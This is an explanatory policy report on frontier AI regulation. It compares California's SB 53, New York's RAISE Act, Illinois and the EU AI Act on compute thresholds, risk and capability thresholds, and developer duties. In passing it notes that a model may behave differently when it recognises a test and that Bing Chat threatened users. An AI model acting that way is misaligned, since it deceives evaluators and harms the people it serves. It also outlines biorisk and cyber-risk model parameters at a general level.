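| How the harm comes about | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control | Same | Same | Open list |
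| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumption above 10^25, which the developer can contest |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Same | Same | None |
| Another way to be covered | None | None | None | Commission designates the model |
| Special limits | None for universities | Only models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research | Disclosure filing applies to models developed, deployed or operated in Illinois | Excludes models still in research or development before they reach the market |
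| Who can change the compute test | Legislature, with yearly official advice | Legislature, with a yearly official report from 2028 | Legislature, with a yearly official report from 2029 | Commission |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The New York and Illinois entries follow the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

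California's definition is easier for courts to apply because casualties and dollars can be counted. The EU's covers slow and widespread harms that California's misses, but officials have to judge what is "significant", and companies may struggle to predict their decisions. California's definition leaves out little that matters to someone worried mainly about mass deaths, apart from supervised cyberattacks. Other laws would have to address discrimination and harms to elections.

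### Why laws count computing power

Ideally, a law about dangerous models would cover models according to how dangerous they are, but developers need to know whether it applies to them before they have a finished model to test. *Recital 111*, one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. It describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act became law.

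Compute is a reasonable approximation because models have generally become more capable as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, both of which take more operations. When California's Department of Technology advises on changing SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can work out in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, and outsiders can at least estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

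A high threshold also spares developers who can't afford to comply. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations excludes almost every university and small company. The legislature intended this, writing in the Act that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. Under *Article 51*, a model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model isn't that capable, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. California doesn't allow this argument, because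 a foundation model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of how well it performs.

SB 53 adds a revenue test. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a "frontier developer" with fairly light duties. A frontier developer whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't stay under the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

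The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer, while a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue would not. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as large only from 2027. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill's threshold was $100 million before legislators raised it. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor guide to whether the company might build something dangerous. The legislature seems to have known this, because the Act's findings warn that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation.

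### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

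PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission gives its compute as 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula's result and is below even 10^23, the rough level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Another example calculates compute from hardware use, with 370,000 H100 chip-hours coming to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip.

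Now take a model near the frontier, with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below California's. If the developer then trains the model further, perhaps to follow instructions or solve harder problems, and this adds 5% to the total, the new figure is 1.008 × 10^26, which exceeds California's threshold too. SB 53 counts the original training together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers.

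The result is different if another company does the extra training. Suppose the original developer lets anyone download the model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds the 5%. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, neither company has used enough, so under California law the model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer. The EU already covers the original developer. It would treat the second company as a provider only if that company had used more than a third of the original compute, which is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that passes that mark with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties itself.

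Many models use only some of their parameters for each token to save computing power, and for these the formula should count only the parameters in use. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its training would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimate, because the model has to generate many answers before the good ones can be rewarded. For a model close to a threshold, the developer's own records will be much more reliable than an outsider's estimate.

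### How the compute test goes wrong

Training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations over time. If the compute needed halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with 7.5 × 10^25, which is under California's line. The law would not apply to a new developer who built that model, even though the danger would be the same.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper, developers can train models that exceed the threshold but are far from the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the following months, and that the threshold reflected 2023 technology. Many of their developers will have a good case that their models don't match the most advanced ones. The AI Office would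 then spend its time reading those arguments instead of examining the models most likely to cause serious harm.

Distillation is a more direct way around the test. A developer trains a small student model on the answers of a large teacher model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which is under both thresholds. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which includes at least the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, but SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

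According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the RAISE Act as first signed gave alternative definitions of a frontier model, only one of which used the threshold of 10^26 operations. The original bill's other definition covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amended Act has only the compute test, which makes New York's law more consistent with California's but removes the rule on distillation.

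All of these thresholds also leave out the computing power a model uses while it answers, the omission Bengio and colleagues noted. A model that can work on a problem for an hour may do better than a larger one that has to answer at once, and connecting a model to other software can make it even more capable. The EU can respond by designating a model individually, and the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The American states would need new legislation to respond.

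The EU's AI Act covers models that stay inside a company less fully than SB 53 does. SB 53 covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, starting when training begins. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission does treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used its best model only to help design the next one might therefore remain outside the Act for some time, even though regulators would particularly want to know about a model that speeds up AI research.

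### Changing the number or covering the company

The compute test can be useful despite these problems. It decides which developers have to look for danger, and a first filter can be crude if its mistakes do little harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Under such a law, wrongly covering a harmless model only means some extra paperwork for its developer. The mistake would be far more serious if the law banned models above the threshold. This defence doesn't extend to dangerous models that the test misses, which get no scrutiny under the law.

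The obvious fix is to let officials change the threshold, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027. Elected politicians therefore keep control over who is regulated, but any change needs a new law. If California changed its threshold and New York did not, the two laws would also lose some of the consistency that New York amended its law to achieve.

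In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself, but using that power takes time and political backing. The AI Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold in the Act's text was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

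Revising the threshold also makes it harder for companies, which plan training runs months ahead, to know which rules will apply. It is also unclear whether to raise or lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, so that ordinary models drop out, but better training methods and distillation are reasons to lower it, and no single number can solve both problems.

Designating models one at a time avoids this difficulty. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, which reproduces that part of the AI Act, begin with a model's parameters, the quality or size of its data and its training compute. *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the level of autonomy and the tools the model can reach. The Commission can therefore designate a small but unusually capable model, though it must first notice the model and then defend its decision to a company that may object. *EU Commission sets out priorities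 for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the same February note postponed further work on the criteria.

A different approach is to regulate the company and everything it builds. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, which would include a well-funded start-up with no sales. The rules would then apply to all of the company's models, including those that were distilled, ran for a long time on each problem or were used only inside the company.

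SB 53 already extends its definition of catastrophic risk beyond frontier models in one place. Its whistleblower chapter, which protects certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk, applies the definition to any "foundation model" the company works on. An employee could therefore report a dangerous distilled model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, even though the company's published framework need not mention it.

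A law that covers companies would work best if the danger stays with a few very large developers. It would not reach a small firm that cheaply distilled a capable model or modified a downloaded one. Research spending is also harder for an outsider to check than revenue, and a large company with many businesses could dispute which of its spending was on AI. A law could combine a company test for the biggest developers with individual designation for unusual models elsewhere. So far the American states have adopted only the first of these, and the EU only the second.

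## Setting thresholds for risk and capability

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require certain developers to look for severe risks, but mostly let them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can set this limit as a risk threshold, defined by harm, or as a capability threshold, defined by what its model can do. The public cares about risk, which nobody can measure directly. Capabilities are much easier to test, but a test score doesn't show how many people are likely to die, so a good rule needs some way to convert between capability and risk.

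### From a scenario to a decision rule

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain how to do the conversion. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

An analyst starts by describing one path to harm, such as a person with little training using a model to carry out a biological attack. The path consists of events that all have to happen: somebody decides to try, obtains the materials, makes the weapon, avoids arrest and releases it. The analyst estimates each event twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with it. For a simple path, the expected harm is then:

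expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the difference in harm between a world with the model and a world without it. If the added harm exceeds the tolerated level, the analyst works backwards to find the capability at which it reaches that level. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests for it.

In a hypothetical case, ten attackers a year each have a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 0.3% with it, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 a year without the model and 30 with it, so the model adds 20.

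Suppose the government tolerates 5 added deaths a year. With ten attackers a year, the model can raise the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2, so safeguards have to remove 75% of the increase. With only one attacker a year, the model adds 2 expected deaths, which is within the tolerance, so the developer doesn't have to do anything.

The model triples an attacker's chance of success in both cases, so any test of the model would give the same result. The cases differ in the number of attackers, which a developer can't find out by testing. Neither companies nor governments can do the whole calculation alone because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

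The model may also change the number of attackers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the danger from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity, and describes it as a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination could raise all three. If the model in the example also doubled the number of attackers to 20, expected deaths would be 60 a year, 50 more than without the model.

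The last step, choosing an ability to test, is difficult. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of making the weapon and then a 10% chance of using it successfully, for the original combined chance of 0.1%. If the model helps only with making the weapon, it raises the first figure to 3%, while the tolerance allows 1.5%. The obvious test is to give novices a harmless version of the laboratory work and see whether the model raises their success rate from 1% to more than 1.5%. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take nearly 8,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. Testers will therefore choose an easier task, or a single part of the work, and somebody has to judge how success at that task relates to success in a real attack.

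### Why the tolerated risk should inform the test

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, with the risk thresholds informing the decision but not determining it.

Part of their case for risk thresholds is consistency. A company that sets each capability threshold separately may be strict about hacking and lax about biological weapons without noticing. Expressing both risks in expected deaths or dollars would reveal the mismatch, although they concede that risk estimates would do so even without a threshold.

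Committing to a number in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody controls the total, and having regulators check the result. A regulator may need to make its own estimates, which takes a lot of expertise.

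A risk threshold could loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely it was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict, as in the example with one attacker.

The strongest objection to risk thresholds is that AI risk estimates are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues don't want a strict rule. Exceeding a threshold might instead oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to let outsiders run more tests. Another objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have too many effects for anyone to foresee or for one company to answer for. Koessler and colleagues agree that this is a problem but think regulators can solve it by specifying which effects count, such as single events that cause large-scale harm.

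Someone also has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Other industries offer precedents, but they vary too widely to settle the question. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the usual British approach is to make operators keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A range like this would suit AI better than a single threshold, because a small error in the risk estimate wouldn't turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

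### How nuclear regulators converted risk into engineering

The United States has already expressed a tolerated risk of death in terms that engineers can calculate. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how long this took. Early regulators could not estimate the probability of a serious accident, so they assumed bad accidents would happen, required designs that could handle them, and judged whether any "undue risk" remained, without asking how safe was safe enough.

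In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study introduced a method for quantifying the risk. It broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 it proposed a set for discussion. The NRC adopted a trial policy in 1983 and a final one in 1986.

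The NRC's 1986 policy set limits relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the tolerated risk of prompt death from a reactor accident was 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The limit for cancer was also 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The 0.1% was a judgement, and many in the industry had argued for 1%.

Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and 0.1% of that is about 5 in 10 million. If, for illustration, a large and early release of radiation has a 3% chance of killing a given person who lives close to the plant, such releases could happen about once in 60,000 years of running a reactor without exceeding the goal. A working limit of one in 100,000 years leaves a margin.

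Engineers can calculate how often pumps, valves and power supplies will fail together, but they can't observe a 5-in-10-million risk of death. Regulators therefore use the frequencies of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material as substitutes for the health goals. The goal for core damage is one event in 10,000 reactor-years. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the substitutes include some margin over the health goals. A capability threshold would similarly be a substitute for a limit on the risk from AI.

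The safety goals also inform decisions without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. The policy, which was not a regulation, mainly influenced how the NRC judged whether new requirements for existing plants were worth their cost.

Nuclear risk estimates also have serious problems. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compares two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The newer plant's calculated accident risk was originally about 13 times the older plant's, but only twice the older plant's after recalculation. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in another type of reactor proved much less reliable in practice than calculated. A critic chose these examples, but they concern machines whose parts engineers understand well.

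The health goals omit some kinds of harm too. The advisory committee discussed losing farmland or a major source of groundwater but proposed no limit for either. The 2011 Fukushima disaster later showed how much harm an accident can do besides killing people with radiation. An AI threshold that counts only deaths would have a similar gap.

### Why the conversion is harder for AI

Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the same isn't true of frontier AI, because the systems have general abilities and people use them in open-ended settings. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

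Misuse also involves an intelligent adversary who, unlike a failing pump, can adapt to safeguards. An attacker who finds one route blocked may try a different model, disguise the request or choose an easier target. A safeguard that stops 75% of today's attempts may therefore stop far fewer once attackers have had time to learn about it, so the success rate in the example isn't a fixed property of the model.

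A mass-casualty attack made possible by AI would have almost no precedent from which to estimate its probability, whereas reactor components fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Even a correct estimate would be hard to confirm. With ten attackers, releasing the model raises the chance of a successful attack in any year from about 1% to about 3%, so most decades would pass without one either way.

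AI also changes faster than risk estimates can be updated. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, but developers replace models within months, and users find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The NRC could limit its calculation to people living near the plant, but a model's users and their victims may be anywhere.

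*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) found the data on cybercrime sparse and contradictory, even though this should be the easiest area to model because attacks are common. Criminals rarely publicise their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

### What the risk models estimate

Several groups have tried to produce numbers anyway. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

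- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make such a virus
- what share the authorities or other defences would stop
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti, who works at GovAI, then asked what would happen if AI reached a specific capability threshold. The threshold would be met if a controlled trial found that AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel found that it also helped produce satisfactory attack plans. He gave each parameter a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave their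 own estimates.

| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

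*The figures in brackets are 90% ranges, and all estimates assume no additional safeguards.*

The central estimates agree fairly well, though the reviewers had seen Righetti's report, so their numbers aren't independent. The ranges are very wide, with Righetti's upper figure for deaths with AI help about 250 times his lower one.

Righetti and the reviewers broadly agree, but the modest gap between their central estimates could change a decision. Righetti estimates 12,000 added deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm, which meets the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' figures imply about 6,000 added deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per life, which a company applying the $100 billion threshold strictly would not count as severe.

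A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Righetti's study covers a different event, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both studies the estimated risk is several times higher with AI help.

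In a later trial, the research group Active Site tested how access to language models affected people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. This is plausible because laboratory skill is one barrier among several, and it means that a threshold based on the laboratory result alone would overstate the change in risk.

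The respondents' forecasts also moved closer together after they saw the trial and each other's answers. Such agreement is useful to a regulator only if the forecasts are also becoming more accurate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overweight a recent, heavily publicised failure, and a whole group can share that bias.

The most detailed models so far cover cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, designed at SaferAI, that would support statements such as "above this test score, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". Murray and Quarks's team applied it to nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and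 the damage. They started from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two standard hacking tests.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated values for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, first separately and then again after discussion. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios the team used a language model playing five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, two quantities that are each 70% lower are enough to produce an elevenfold difference in the total.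 The two groups' estimates of how much AI raised total risk did differ by more than a factor of ten in places.

AI from autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

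Risk models are still useful even if their estimates of total risk are wrong. They can show where people disagree. If two experts differ only on how many criminals would attempt an attack, police data might settle the matter, but more tests of the AI model would not. Risk models can also identify the step where AI helps most, so that the developer knows where to put safeguards.

Other researchers are more doubtful that numerical risk estimates are good enough yet to set thresholds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives its judgements on AI-enabled coordination in words rather than numbers, and with low confidence. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size, but asks whether policymakers would ever estimate such losses before a disaster happens. Jackson and colleagues conclude that experts don't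 yet agree on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

### How companies and the EU set thresholds now

With estimates this uncertain, companies have good reason to rely on capability thresholds. Their thresholds should still include a safety margin, because a test may underestimate a model and a safeguard may fail. Google's framework includes a version of this margin, an alert set below the critical capability level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google said a later version might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

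*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that margins like this are often missing and that frameworks rarely set a limit for all risks combined. A model could pass by falling just below each of the thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, although the combined risk might be more than the company would accept from any one of them. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

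The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has more structured requirements. Signatories must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights.

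For every systemic risk it identifies, the developer must define measurable tiers and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes the relevant text. The developer must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin to account for later improvements in the model, weak tests, and safeguards that people get around.

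These rules address the missing margins, but the developer still chooses where each tier begins and how large the margin is. A developer could set its next tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining that term, so the AI Office has to decide whether a developer's method is good enough when experts haven't agreed on a standard.

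### Who chooses the numbers

Critics have questioned companies' thresholds since companies first published them. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model, and found no rigorous justification for those numbers. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, but the criticism applies to any threshold given without reasons. If nobody knows why a company set a threshold at 1,000 deaths, it is hard to object when the company raises it to 10,000.

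The definitions are also incompatible. An attack that killed 500 people would have been too small for Anthropic's 2023 definition, but its death toll would be nearly ten times California's minimum. OpenAI's figure of $100 billion is 100 times California's figure for property damage. Two companies can therefore both report that their models pose no severe risk and mean quite different things. Kasirzadeh adds that a definition focused on one model's direct effects leaves out harm from several models that are each below the threshold but dangerous in combination.

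Developers also assess their own models. Newman and colleagues, who study AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, object that Google alone decided how to set its threshold, whether Gemini had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug manufacturers don't make the final decision on the safety of their own products, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds as well as check them. Their group has published its own proposals for eight kinds of risk, so it has a stake in how thresholds are set. The companies argue that they know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks. That is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but it gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate.

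Governments could take over part of the work of setting thresholds without waiting for better risk models. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed that countries agree on interim thresholds in words, such as a model's ability to copy itself or help synthesise dangerous biological material, and turn them into numbers later. It argued that regulators of radiation and food safety had also started from expert consensus where data was scarce. Governments could also provide an official range for how many people are likely to attempt each kind of attack, which companies can't supply. In the example, that number alone determined whether the developer had to cut the model's help by 75% or could release the model unchanged.

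## Choosing what developers must do when evidence is uncertain

A threshold determines when a developer has to act, but lawmakers must also choose what the developer has to do, usually before anyone understands the risk well. The evidence dilemma therefore applies to duties as well as tests. An early duty may cost a lot and prevent nothing, but waiting could leave no time to respond if models suddenly improve. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gave this warning in a passage that California's Assembly privacy committee quoted while considering SB 53.

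### The case for strong evidence first

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before they began training a model. Newsom objected that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several arguments of this kind to criticise them. One comes from an article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, in which they argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risk.

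Laws are hard to undo, which is a good reason to be careful about passing them. An article in Lawfare argues that regulating too early does more damage than studying the problem further, because rules written for old technology continue to apply to new technology. Its example is the compute threshold, and the EU's slow review of its own threshold supports the point. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* adds that AI is a collection of very different methods, so a single rule tends to restrict harmless uses or miss new ones.

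Waiting can also be valuable in itself. The Dispatch compares it to a real option in finance, which gives a company the right to invest later without obliging it to. The comparison is limited because the option to prevent a catastrophe expires once the catastrophe happens.

Policy analyst Dean Ball favors waiting to regulate AI, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He opposed SB 1047 because regulation creates path dependency, meaning that early choices limit later ones, and he thinks premature rules could cause the outcomes their authors fear. For example, if a law required every developer to pass one test, companies would train their models for it and testing firms would build a business on it, so both would have a reason to oppose a better test.

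An expensive rule needs stronger evidence than a cheap one. Suppose a disaster would do $10 billion of damage and a rule would certainly prevent it. If the rule costs $50 million a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. If it costs $5 billion a year, the chance must be above 50%. Even an estimate as vague as "between 1% and 10%" therefore justifies the cheap rule but not the expensive one. Real rules prevent only part of the harm, so the chance would have to be somewhat higher in both cases. The argument for strong evidence thus applies mainly to expensive rules. Ball supports SB 53, which is much cheaper to obey than SB 1047 would have been.

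### How waiting can stop evidence from appearing

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence but object that AI companies control much of it and have reasons not to share it. For example, in 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions that led to them, and nobody could force it to publish one.

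Companies may not write down evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault can later help an opposing lawyer win over a jury. A government that waits for companies to document dangers voluntarily may therefore wait a long time. A lack of accidents isn't very reassuring either. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record made engineers more likely to neglect warnings.

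The paper also compares calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' delaying tactics, and points out that five of the 17 researchers hadn't disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the researchers' argument was wrong. People can sincerely ask for more evidence, even if tobacco companies once did so as a delaying tactic.

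The paper's more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because they produce information.

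Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering frontier models with the government, reporting risk assessments and documenting how to shut a model down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Companies may fear that paperwork will lead to government control. The paper replies that this would happen only if the information convinced policymakers that they needed to do more. Events in 2026 make this less reassuring. In *What Should Be Done*, written in June, Ball describes an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT 5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request.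 Ball says the voluntary process had become a licensing system with no published standard, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

Ball works at OpenAI, which loses money when the government delays its models, though he writes in a personal capacity. His account also supports writing the rules down, because a government frightened of a model will probably intervene with or without a law, and companies can at least plan around a published rule. Ball now wants clear and predictable regulation.

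He also argues that developers can learn what good safeguards look like only from large-scale use by real people. This is probably true of a safeguard that blocks too many harmless requests, because users complain and the company can adjust it. But large-scale use is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

### From a promise to a shutdown order

Existing and proposed duties for developers range from making a public promise to turning off a model when ordered to. As the duties get stricter, officials have to make harder judgements.

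| Source of the duty | What the developer does | What officials must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promises internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nothing, because no agency supervises it |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and follows it | Whether the framework covers the required subjects, and whether the company kept to it |
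| EU Code of Practice | Sets measurable risk tiers with safety margins and justifies its decisions | Whether the company's methods and margins are good enough |
| California's proposals, November 2026 | Meets standards set by the state, undergoes independent testing and can shut its models down | Which standards reduce risk, and whether a catastrophe is imminent |

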